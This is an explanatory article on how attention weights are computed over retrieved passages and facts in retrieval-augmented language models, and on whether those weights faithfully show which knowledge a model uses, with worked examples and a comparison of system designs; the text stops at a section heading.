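# Attention weights over retrieved knowledge, and whether they show what a model uses

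## How attention weights a set of retrieved items

Attention lets a neural network draw on several sources in unequal amounts. The network gives each source a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 1, and passes the weighted sum of the sources to its next part. The sources may be the words of a sentence, the regions of an image, or facts and passages that a system has retrieved to help answer a question. For retrieved items, the weights seem to show how much each one contributed to the answer, such as 67 per cent from one passage and 24 per cent from another. The weights are easy to extract, and researchers and developers often present them as a record of the knowledge behind an answer. That interpretation is disputed, and part of the dispute is about how the weights are calculated.

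### Why a model fetches outside knowledge

A language model is a network that predicts text. During training, it stores what it learns in its parameters, which number in the billions in a large model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as "frozen snapshots of world knowledge", since the parameters can hold nothing later than the training text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a general-purpose model knows little about private documents and specialist rules, and that it tends to produce confident falsehoods, or hallucinations, about things it doesn't know reliably.

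The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplies the model with passages from an outside store while it writes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Lewis and colleagues split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage into a vector, or list of numbers, and another turned the question into a vector of the same length. The system then fetched the passages whose vectors had the largest dot product with the question's vector (the dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries). A language model received these passages, five or ten at a time during training, and wrote an answer. Lewis and colleagues noted as advantages of keeping knowledge outside the parameters that people can revise it directly and inspect what the model had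 access to. Being able to inspect the passages leads to interest in the weights, because a reader who can see ten passages will want to know which of them mattered.

Retrieval still helps recent models. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models questions about fast-changing facts, first without web search and then with it. Every model improved with search, by 2.1 to 30.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4, the best of them, went from 48.6 to 70.1 per cent.

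The same experiments show how much retrieved pages vary in quality. A search for the person with the most Album of the Year awards can return a page that was correct until February 2024, a newer page that counts only performing artists, and an unreliable page with an invented figure. Hu and colleagues reran questions that a model had got wrong, giving it only the pages that held the answer. If the model then succeeded, they put the other pages back and tested it again. In the two strongest systems, failures of reasoning after retrieval outnumbered failures to find the evidence. In most of these reasoning failures, the model answered correctly with only the good pages but got the question wrong once the misleading ones were put back.

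A retriever therefore returns a mix of more and less useful items. The term "retrieved item" covers passages of text as well as facts or chains of facts from a knowledge graph, which stores statements in the form subject, relation, object. Attention is the most common way for a model to favour the useful items over the rest.

### One attention step

Each step uses three kinds of vector. The query represents the information the model needs at that step. Every item has a key, which the model compares with the query, and a value, which the item contributes if its key matches the query well. The network computes an item's key and value from the same underlying vector but with two separately learned matrices, so how well an item matches the query is distinct from what it contributes.

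Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the version that most language models now build on. For a query $q$ and items with keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, it runs in three stages:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} \qquad\quad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \qquad\quad o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

The score $s_i$ is the dot product of the query and the item's key, divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The middle formula, the softmax function, raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, then divides each result by their total to get the attention weights $\alpha_i$. The output $o$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

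Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the retriever returns three passages. Passage A says the capital is Canberra, passage B says it is Sydney, and passage C is about Australian rainfall. Assume each passage has one key and one value, and the scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula does not check whether a passage is true, so B, which is false, gets almost three times the weight of C because it resembles an answer to the question.

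For the last stage, suppose each value vector has two entries, the first pushing the model towards "Canberra" and the second towards "Sydney". If A's value is (1, 0), B's is (0, 1) and C's is (0, 0), the output is (0.67, 0.24), which pushes the model towards both answers but more strongly towards "Canberra".

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that softmax gives one item nearly all the weight. If the entries of the query and the key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. The original transformer used keys with 64 entries, so a typical dot product would be about 8 in magnitude. Suppose the three passages had dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives the scores above. Without the division, passage A would get 0.9997 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products also make softmax's gradient,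 which training uses to adjust the parameters, nearly zero.

Small changes to the scores show how the weights depend on one another. Some rows add up to slightly more or less than 1 because of rounding.

| Change to the example | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scores 2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| B's score rises to 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| All three scores equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
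| All scores doubled | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| All scores halved | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

In the second row only B has changed, but A's weight falls by 0.20. The weights must add up to a fixed total, so one item's weight may fall solely because other items in the set have changed.

The third row shows what happens if the retriever returns three passages about rainfall. They share the whole weight, however useless they are. Softmax responds only to the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as scores of −8, −9 and −10. A reader can therefore conclude from a weight of 0.67 that A matched the query better than the other passages did, but not that it matched well. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains that when no token is relevant, the weight must still go somewhere, and trained models often send it to an "attention sink", usually the first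 token of the text.

Some designs let the weights sum to less than 1. One adds a learned constant, $e^{b}$, to the denominator of the softmax, as if there were one more item with an empty value. With $b = 0$, the weights of A, B and C would sum to 0.92, and three passages that each scored −5 would receive 0.02 between them. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as computing the ordinary weights and multiplying them all by one number between 0 and 1. The total can therefore shrink when nothing matches, but the items keep their order and proportions.

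The last two rows of the table show the weights sharpening and flattening. Engineers control this with a temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores and a temperature of 2 halves them. As the temperature approaches zero, the top item's weight approaches 1, and this limit is called "hard" attention. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) notes that training large transformers with hard attention tends to work badly in practice. It also argues that the weights of ordinary softmax inevitably spread out as the number of items grows. In the example, if the retriever returns a hundred rainfall passages with a score of 0 instead of one, A's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.07, even though its score is unchanged and still the highest. So it makes little sense to compare weights across questions with different numbers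 of items.

### From one step to an answer

A real language model takes many such steps for every word it writes. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. In the transformer, the design Vaswani and colleagues introduced, those vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so earlier content carries through.

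The attention part of a layer has several heads. Each head has its own learned matrices for queries, keys and values, so it computes its own attention weights. The layer then joins the heads' outputs and mixes them with another matrix. The original transformer was a translation system with six layers in the half that produced the translation. Each of those layers had eight heads that attended to the source sentence, so each output token had 48 sets of weights over the source. A reader who wants a single weight for a source word has to pick one of the 48 sets or find a way to combine them.

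After its last layer, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score for how suitable that token is as the next one. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These are easy to confuse with attention weights because both are positive numbers that sum to 1, but a weight of 0.67 on passage A does not mean that the model will answer "Canberra" with a probability of 67 per cent. That probability also depends on the values, the other heads, the feed-forward parts and all the later layers.

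This structure makes the weights somewhat informative. The feed-forward parts process each token separately, so if passage A is in the model's input as text, its content can reach the answer's tokens only through attention. If every head in every layer gave A's tokens a weight of exactly zero, A could not affect the answer. But softmax never produces an exact zero, and A's content can also reach the answer indirectly. Attention may carry it into the question's tokens in an early layer, then from those tokens into the answer's in a later layer, where the weights will fall on the question instead of A.

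### Where attention came from

Attention in its present form began with machine translation. Earlier neural systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector and translated from that, and they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for each source word and had the system compute a new weighted sum of these vectors before producing each output word. On English-to-French translation, this raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The paper also displays the weights as grids of source words against translated words. In one grid, the high weights linking "European Economic Area" to "zone économique européenne" run in reverse because the French word order is reversed.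 Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that such grids show which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word.

Memory networks applied the idea to stored facts. The first, described in *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), selected one stored sentence at a time. When asked where the milk is, it scored every sentence and selected the best one ("Joe left the milk"). It then scored them all again using both the question and that sentence, selected the one about Joe travelling to the office, and answered "office". Training it required labels that marked the supporting sentences. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) replaced the selection of single sentences with softmax weights over all of them, which let the network learn from questions and answers alone. Each sentence had one vector for matching and another for output,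 corresponding to what were later called the key and value. By 2016 other researchers had built key-value versions for larger stores of facts.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues printed the attention weights beside the stories. For the question "Where is John?", the sentence that puts John in the bathroom received a weight of 0.60 on the first pass through the memory and 0.98 on the second, while the weight on an outdated sentence about the bedroom fell from 0.37 to 0.02. They took this as a sign that the network had learned to focus on the correct sentences. They judged correctness by the dataset's labels, which mark the sentences a person needs in order to answer. The match with these labels is good evidence that the network gave high weights to relevant facts, but weaker evidence about how it reached its answer.

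Researchers adopted the same practice for image captioning. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) showed the weights as bright patches over photographs. They saw an advantage in being able to visualise what the model "sees", including when a caption was wrong. They interpreted a weight as either the probability that a region is the right place to focus on or the region's relative importance in the blend. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which moves information between words only through attention, and suggested that attention might also make models more interpretable as a side benefit.

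By then, it was common to read attention weights as explanations. Li and colleagues had written in 2016 that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Brauwers and Frasincar's *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) still calls each weight "a direct indication" of how important an input is relative to the others. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quotes Li's sentence and cites half a dozen other papers with similar views. Jain and Wallace pointed out that this reading assumes the inputs with large weights are responsible for the output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested that assumption.

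## Where the weighting happens in models that use retrieved knowledge

The assumption that Jain and Wallace questioned is safer in some systems than in others, depending largely on where the weight is applied. Some designs multiply a fact's vector by the weight early on and then transform the result in many later steps, while others multiply a probability by the weight at the very end. Most systems that use retrieved knowledge follow one of five designs. The two oldest are now rarely used, but they are the easiest to analyse. The main question for each design is whether a retrieved item can affect the answer by a route that its weight does not measure. If it can, a low weight is poor evidence that the item had no effect.

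### Blending fact vectors

The earliest systems treated each stored fact as one item in a single attention step. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that answers questions about films. A fact such as "Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott" takes up one memory slot, with the subject and relation as the key and the object as the value. The question "Who directed Blade Runner?" matches that key, so the network takes in a vector for Ridley Scott.

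An index first narrowed the store to facts that shared a reasonably rare word with the question. The network then computed softmax weights over those facts, added the weighted sum of their values to the question's vector, and searched again with the result. Each search is a "hop", so there is one weight per fact per hop. If $q$ is the question's vector, $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the outputs of two hops, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are learned matrices, the vector that selects the answer is

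$$q_3 = R_2\big(R_1(q + o_1) + o_2\big) = R_2R_1q + R_2R_1o_1 + R_2o_2$$

A fact from the first hop contributes to the middle term. It also changes the query for the second hop, and so every weight there, but the fact's first-hop weight does not measure this effect. The term $R_2R_1q$ contains no facts, so the network can favour an answer because of the question's wording, even though the weights over the facts still add up to 1.

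A weight can also apply to something other than the text printed beside it. When the network used Wikipedia instead of a knowledge graph, the key was a short window of words, and the value was either the word at its centre or the title of the article. If the value was the title, a high weight beside a sentence about Harrison Ford means that the network received the title, "Blade Runner", and not the sentence. Separating keys from values in this way raised accuracy from 78.5 to 93.9 per cent with a hand-built graph and from 69.9 to 76.2 per cent with Wikipedia text.

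Mihaylov and Frank (2018), in *Knowledgeable Reader*, gave every word of a text its own weights over the retrieved facts. Their system read 20 sentences of a children's story and chose, from ten candidates, the word missing from the next sentence. In its standard setting, it retrieved 50 facts for each question from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. It then gave each word in the story and the question a new vector, half of it the word's original vector and half the weighted sum of the facts. The stories were about 460 words long, so each question involved about 23,000 weights.

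In one of their examples, a character brushes aside the feathers from a bird's ____ and kisses its closed eyes. The missing word is "head", and the fact with the highest weight from the question was "ear, part of, head". That fact gives little reason to choose "head", since the sentence never mentions ears. It helped because its value was the vector for its object, "head".

Mihaylov and Frank presented the weights as a way to trace the facts behind a particular answer. Their system compared the blank in the question with each candidate's occurrences in the story four times, with facts added to both, to only one or the other, or to neither. It then added up the results using learned multipliers. In one trained version, the comparison that bypassed the facts had the largest multiplier, 2.13, against 1.41, 1.49 and 1.84 for the others. Adding facts raised accuracy on common nouns from 64.8 to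 67.6 per cent. The display of weights looks much the same whether or not the facts made a difference to the answer.

An item can also be a path, a chain of facts that links a word in the question to a word in a candidate answer. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Commonsense Knowledge Graph in Pretrained Models for Social Commonsense Tasks*, tried paths but abandoned them because ConceptNet does not separate the senses of a word. For example, the path from "barbecue" to "attend" ran through "dish" and "serve". They instead used attention over up to 30 single facts, which raised accuracy from 78.0 to 79.2 per cent. Other systems do weight whole paths, but a single weight for a path cannot show which link in it mattered.

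### Mixing output distributions

The original RAG system put its weights at the other end of the computation. It had no attention step that ranged across passages. Lewis and colleagues ran the language model separately on each passage, together with the question, and then mixed the predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $z$ a passage. The weight $p(z \mid x)$ is a softmax over the retriever's scores for the fetched passages, so it has the same form as an attention weight. The other factor is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ when $z$ is the only passage it reads.

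In the earlier example of three passages about Australia, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 with passage A alone and "Sydney" 0.85 with B alone. Passage C is about rainfall, so with C alone the model relies on its own memory and gives "Canberra" 0.50 and "Sydney" 0.30.

| Passage | Weight | "Canberra" given this passage | Share of the total for "Canberra" | "Sydney" given this passage | Share of the total for "Sydney" |
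|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.90 | 89.6% | 0.05 | 12.4% |
| B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 3.7% | 0.85 | 77.5% |
| C | 0.09 | 0.50 | 6.7% | 0.30 | 10.1% |
| Total | 1 | 0.668 | 100% | 0.268 | 100% |

Each share is the weight times the probability, divided by the total. For A and "Canberra" that is 0.665 × 0.90 = 0.599, out of 0.668. No other design here gives exact shares for a whole answer. The shares differ a good deal from the weights. B has a weight of 0.24 whichever answer the system gives, but it supplies under 4 per cent of the probability of "Canberra" and over three quarters of the probability of "Sydney". Finding out which passage is behind an answer requires the share, because the retriever sets the weights before the language model produces anything.

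Even a passage's exact share does not predict what would happen without it. If B is removed, the weights of A and C rise to 0.88 and 0.12, and the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.67 to 0.85. B contributed a little to "Canberra" but lowered its probability overall, because it took weight that would have gone mostly to A.

The share also doesn't show where the knowledge came from. In the example, C gets credit for 6.7 per cent of "Canberra" without mentioning the city. Lewis and colleagues tested the real system on Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and found that it answered 11.8 per cent of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. In early experiments with story writing, the retriever "collapsed" and fetched the same documents for every input, and the language model learned to ignore them. The formula still produces weights and shares when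 this happens. On a set of search-engine questions, the system learned to fetch one group of documents whenever retrieval was unlikely to help, much like an attention sink.

The formula above treats the answer as a whole. Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that mixes the predictions afresh for each token. Every prediction depends on the words already written, so a passage that determined an early word affects all the later ones. They plotted each document's share while the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. The document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* had a high share at the word "Sun", and then the shares levelled out. When the language model was given only the words "The Sun", it completed the title from memory. The document had in effect determined the title, but its share at the remaining words did not show this.

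Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, mixed probabilities in a simpler way. They paired a language model with a store of 103 million entries, one for each word of its training text. An entry's key was a vector for the preceding text, and its value was the word that came next. To predict a word, the system fetched the 1,024 nearest entries, turned their distances into softmax weights, and added together the weights of entries that agreed on the next word. The final prediction combined this distribution with the model's own:

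$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$$

The best value of $\lambda$ on that text was 0.25, so an entry with a weight of 0.4 added 0.1 to the probability of its word. The other three quarters of the prediction came from the model's parameters. Since the store held the same text that the model had trained on, a sentence could affect the prediction both as a weighted neighbour and through training, where it had no weight.

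Copy networks use attention weights themselves as probabilities. In the summarising system of See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, the attention weight on a word of a news article was also its chance of being the word to copy. A number $g$, between 0 and 1, set the balance between choosing a word from the vocabulary and copying one:

$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + (1-g)\,A(w)$$

Here $V(w)$ is the probability of the word $w$ when the network chooses from the vocabulary, and $A(w)$ is the total attention weight on the places where $w$ occurs in the article. If $g$ is 0.2 and a name has an attention weight of 0.5, copying adds 0.4 to that name's probability. The weights therefore determine the contribution from copying exactly, as they do in the RAG mixture. But the same weights also blend the article's vectors, and the blend helps to determine both $V(w)$ and $g$. When the network writes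 that Germany "beat" Argentina, it may be attending to "victorious" in the article. "Victorious" then affects the summary through the vocabulary probabilities, and its attention weight does not measure the size of that effect.

Most systems no longer mix by passage. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) reproduces both RAG formulas, but describes them as the initial form of the method.

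### Attending across separately encoded passages

Running the model once per passage has an obvious drawback, which is that no run can combine two passages. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, removed it with a design they called Fusion-in-Decoder. It uses a transformer in two halves, an encoder that reads and a decoder that writes. The encoder processes each passage separately, with a copy of the question attached. The decoder then attends to the tokens of all the passages at once:

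$$a = D\big([E(p_1);\, E(p_2);\, \dots;\, E(p_n)]\big)$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder, $a$ the answer, and each $p_i$ a passage with its question. The system read 100 passages of up to 250 tokens each. It answered 51.4 per cent of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 44.5 per cent for the RAG mixture. Going from 10 passages to 100 added 3.5 points, while most systems that extracted a span of text stopped improving at 10 to 20 passages.

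A single weight refers to one token of one passage and is assigned by one head in one layer of the decoder. Getting a figure for a whole passage requires adding up the weights of its tokens and combining the heads and layers. The sum is complicated by the copy of the question attached to each passage. The encoder mixes each copy with its passage, so weight on the question's words in the copy attached to passage A may bring in content from A.

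Because the passages are encoded separately, the vectors for A's tokens contain nothing from B, so a weight on them cannot bring in information from B. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), a later study of the design, also notes that the order of the passages does not affect the prediction. The decoder then mixes information from the passages. What one layer takes from A stays in the answer token's vector and shapes the queries of the next layers. Later tokens of the answer can attend to that token instead of to A.

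Some successors no longer encode passages separately. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) lets the encoder pass information between passages through a shared global representation, and it beat the previous best result on Natural Questions by 2.5 points with a quarter of the parameters. In such a system, attention to one passage's tokens may draw on information that came from another passage.

### Passages in the prompt

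The usual method today is to paste the passages into the prompt, ahead of the question, and the language model processes them with its ordinary attention. By 2024 this was what "RAG" normally meant. *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) defines it as retrieving pieces of documents and joining them to the question as a prompt. This method doesn't use the mixture formula, so each passage no longer has a single weight.

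The remaining weights are between tokens, and there are very many of them. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it has 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens. A passage of 100 tokens and an answer of 10 therefore have about a million weights directly between them. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has over 500 million weights, because each token attends to itself and to every token before it.

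The weights inside the prompt are the hardest to interpret. If the passages stand in the order A, B, C, the tokens of B can attend to those of A, and from the second layer on their vectors may contain information from A. The question comes last, so its tokens can attend to all three passages. A weight on a token of B therefore shows attention to that position, whose vector may also contain information from A. Wang and colleagues give these dependencies between tokens as a reason attention over a long prompt is hard to interpret.

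Suppose the word "capital" in the question puts 0.50 of its attention on passage A in an early layer. In a later layer, the token that produces the answer puts 0.80 of its attention on "capital" and 0.05 on A. Multiplying the weights along each route gives A a weight of 0.05 directly and 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 through "capital". This calculation ignores the value vectors and feed-forward layers, so it doesn't measure A's real effect, but it shows how a chart of the answer token's attention to the passages could miss most of what came from A.

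The same applies to systems whose names suggest a separate attention step for knowledge. In *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) described "external attention" to a knowledge graph, a dictionary and a bank of earlier questions. They appended this material to the input as text, and the model's self-attention covered everything together. With one language model, accuracy on a development set rose from 83.8 to 90.8 per cent. They valued the design because the model could reason freely between the knowledge and the question, and they expected explicit knowledge to make its decisions more transparent. People can see what knowledge the model was given, but because information moves freely between the knowledge and the question, the weight on an item does not reflect that item alone.

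### Attention to a store inside the layers

A newer group of systems keeps the knowledge out of the prompt and lets the language model's layers attend to it directly. *Extended Mind Transformers* (Klett and Ahle, 2024) first runs documents through the model and saves the keys and values that each layer computes for each token. When the model later answers a question, each layer selects, for each token, the few saved tokens whose keys are most similar to that token's query. An ordinary softmax then assigns weights across the selected tokens and the prompt together. All other saved tokens get a weight of exactly zero at that step.

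Klett and Ahle tested the method on Wikipedia articles in which they had changed the facts. In the article on the song "These Boots Were Made for Walking", they replaced the songwriter, Lee Hazlewood, with Terry Allen, so that a model relying on its own memory would give the wrong name. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered 72 of 200 questions correctly on documents of about 8,000 tokens. It got only five right when just the last third or the last half of its layers had access to the store, so the knowledge evidently does not enter at one late point where a reader could inspect it.

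The system can also list the saved tokens that the model selected most often, over all layers, while it produced a word. Klett and Ahle call these lists "causal citations" and contrast them with ordinary RAG, where a passage may be in the prompt without affecting the answer. Their argument holds for tokens that no layer selected, since those tokens cannot contribute their vectors. It is weaker for selected tokens, because the list counts selections, and a selected token may still receive very little weight in the softmax. Each saved vector also comes from a pass over the surrounding text, so it may hold content from neighbouring tokens that the model never selected.

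Changing how many saved tokens a model can select gives better evidence of what it uses. One model was asked when the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck became a French citizen. Its answer was the early 1960s with five saved tokens per query, the early 1970s with six, and 1971 with seven, eight or thirty. The answer clearly depended on the saved tokens, although this does not show which of them was decisive.

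KBLaM, the system of Wang and colleagues, stores facts instead of text. A sentence encoder, followed by a small learned adapter, turns each fact into one key and one value for every layer. The facts cannot attend to one another, so each vector stands for one fact and nothing else. The tokens of the prompt attend to the facts and to earlier tokens in a single softmax. If fact $m$ has the score $s_m$ and token $i$ of the prompt has the score $t_i$, the weight of the fact is

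$$\alpha_m = \frac{\frac{C}{M}\,e^{s_m}}{\frac{C}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s_j} + \sum_i e^{t_i}}$$

where $M$ is the number of facts and $C$ is fixed at 100. The factor $C/M$ keeps a large store from drowning out the question. With 10,000 facts, 50 tokens of prompt and equal scores throughout, the facts would otherwise take 99.5 per cent of the weight. With the factor they take 67 per cent. It also means that the size of a weight depends on the size of the store. In the same example, going from 100 facts to 10,000 cuts the weight of each fact by a factor of a hundred, with no change in how well it matches.

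Wang and colleagues reported that the weights are highly interpretable. They averaged the 32 heads of the 15th layer and found that the fact needed for a question had the highest weight most of the time, even in large stores and without any training aimed at the weights. The other layers did not show this pattern. In the early layers the facts' vectors were nearly alike, so they suspected that these vectors work as a general instruction on how to use the store. When they inserted the facts only in every tenth layer, the model stopped declining questions whose answers were not in the store. A weight in an early layer may therefore have little to do with what the fact says. The 15th layer's weights are a good guide to which fact matches the question, but facts also enter the prompt's tokens at other layers and can affect the answer from there without showing up in those weights.

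Later work has concentrated on larger stores. *SR-KI* (2025) keeps the single softmax over facts and prompt, and supervises the attention during training. Wang and colleagues had thought such supervision could be counterproductive because nobody knew which heads or layers to train. *AtlasKV* (2025) handles knowledge graphs with a billion facts using resources that grow with the cube root of the number of facts, which for a billion is 1,000. It therefore can't score every fact, and most never get a weight. Sparse attention similarly computes weights only for the tokens in ordinary text that best match the query. In all these systems, a missing weight means that an item was not selected before the weighting at that step. It may have been selected in another layer or for another token.

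### Which routes the weights miss

| Design | What one weight refers to | Other routes to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blended fact vectors | One fact, for one hop or one word | Changing the query for the next hop |
| Output mixture, whole answer | One passage | None, apart from taking weight from other passages |
| Output mixture, token by token | One passage | Words already written |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | One token of one passage, in one head | Later decoder layers and words already written |
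| Passages in the prompt | One position in the text, in one head | Any later token, including those of other passages |
| Store inside the layers | One fact or saved token, in one head | Prompt tokens that took it in at another layer |

Only the mixture over whole answers closes the side routes, because the model never sees two passages together. This is a serious limitation when a question requires combining passages. To say whether two films have the same director, a system may need one page for each film, and a model that reads a single page per run never has both facts at once. Izacard and Grave attribute part of their gain over the RAG mixture to processing the passages jointly. Joint processing helps the later designs combine evidence better, but it also makes their weights harder to interpret.

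## What it means for a model to use a piece of knowledge

How much these side routes matter depends on what a reader takes an attention weight to show. "The model used passage A" can mean that A was on topic, that the model attended to it, that the answer would have been different without it, or that A's text supports the answer. Researchers measure each of these differently, and a passage can score high on one and zero on another.

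### Five properties of a retrieved item

Relevance is how well an item bears on the question, which a person can judge without running the model. The attention weight is the share of attention the item gets in one attention step. The item's contribution is what it adds at that step, which is its weight times its value vector, $\alpha_i v_i$. Influence is how much the model's output changes when someone removes or alters the item. Support is whether the item's text backs up the answer, even if the model did not rely on it.

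Relevance, which relates an item to the question, is easy to confuse with support, which relates it to a particular answer. The passage that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital is relevant to the question about the capital, but it supports only the answer "Sydney".

For any two of the five properties, one can hold without the other. Most of the cases below reuse the three passages from the earlier example, where A names Canberra, B names Sydney and C is about rainfall. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, their values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the system answers "Canberra".

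| Pair | A case where they differ |
|---|---|
| Relevance and weight | Three rainfall passages with equal scores get 0.33 each, though none of them bears on the question. |
| Relevance and contribution | In Mihaylov and Frank's system, "ear, part of, head" had little to do with the sentence about feathers, but it contributed the vector for "head". |
| Relevance and influence | A passage states the answer, but the model knows it already and gives the same answer without the passage. |
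| Relevance and support | B is about Australia's capital but contradicts "Canberra". |
| Weight and contribution | C has a weight of 0.09 but adds nothing, because its value is (0, 0). |
| Weight and influence | If the retriever returns A twice, each copy gets 0.40, but deleting one copy leaves the answer as it was. |
| Weight and support | B gets 0.24 of the weight although it contradicts the answer. |
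| Contribution and influence | C adds nothing, but deleting it raises the other weights and moves the output from (0.67, 0.24) to (0.73, 0.27). |
| Contribution and support | A fourth passage also names Canberra but gets a weight near zero. It supports the answer fully and adds almost nothing. |
| Influence and support | In the RAG mixture, removing B raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.67 to 0.85, though B does not support that answer. |

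### Faithful and plausible explanations

People tend to accept an explanation that looks sensible, whether or not it is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process behind the model's output. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

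Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot test faithfulness by inspecting explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

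They also advise against testing faithfulness with human-written labels, because such labels record what a model should do. The match between memory networks' weights and such labels therefore makes the weights plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers usually change the input or the model and observe what happens to the output.

### Deleting and masking items

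The simplest way to measure influence is to delete one item and run the model again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, keep the model's original answer $y$ fixed and calculate how much less likely it becomes without passage $d$:

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y \mid q, C) - \log p(y \mid q, C \setminus \{d\})\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $C$ is the set of retrieved passages and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. In the RAG mixture from the previous section, if "Canberra" counts as one token, passage A scores 1.17, B scores −0.24 and C scores −0.02. The negative scores mean that removing either B or C makes "Canberra" more likely, which an attention weight could not show because it is never negative.

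The method takes little compute because the answer stays fixed. Ten passages require eleven runs, and the model does not have to generate any new text. However, the score covers only the original wording, so it does not show what the model would have written without the passage.

Liu and colleagues used this deletion score to show how relevance differs from influence. They built sets of up to 24 passages in which exactly two contained correct answers, and checked whether each measure ranked those two above the rest. They scored the rankings by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. When the other passages came from unrelated questions, two standard measures of similarity to the question scored close to 1. One was based on shared words and the other on vectors. The deletion score reached 0.829 with 24 passages. The researchers then replaced the unrelated passages with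 ones that were on the right topic but did not contain an answer. With three passages, the similarity measures fell to 0.444 and 0.484, while deletion scored 0.876. Similarity to the question identifies passages on the right topic, so it no longer helps identify the answers when every passage is on topic.

Masking is a variant of deletion in which researchers cover an item or replace it with neutral text, so that everything else stays in its place. Liu and colleagues ranked passages using deletion and using replacement with neutral text, on sets where several passages repeated the same answers. They measured how many of the answers the top-ranked passages covered together. The top passages covered 0.144 more than under a random ranking when ranked by deletion and 0.134 more when ranked by replacement, so the choice made little difference there.

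A common objection is that both methods create unusual inputs. Mask markers and text with gaps may not have appeared in a model's training data, so the output could change because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) accepts part of this objection, but argues that for a given trained model the cause of the change is not in doubt, since replacing the words changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might respond differently, but it would be a different model. The paper still calls the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", meaning roughly that they do not give people the information they expect from an explanation. The objection is weaker when whole passages are removed instead of single words, because a prompt with nine passages looks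 much like a prompt with ten.

### Duplicate passages

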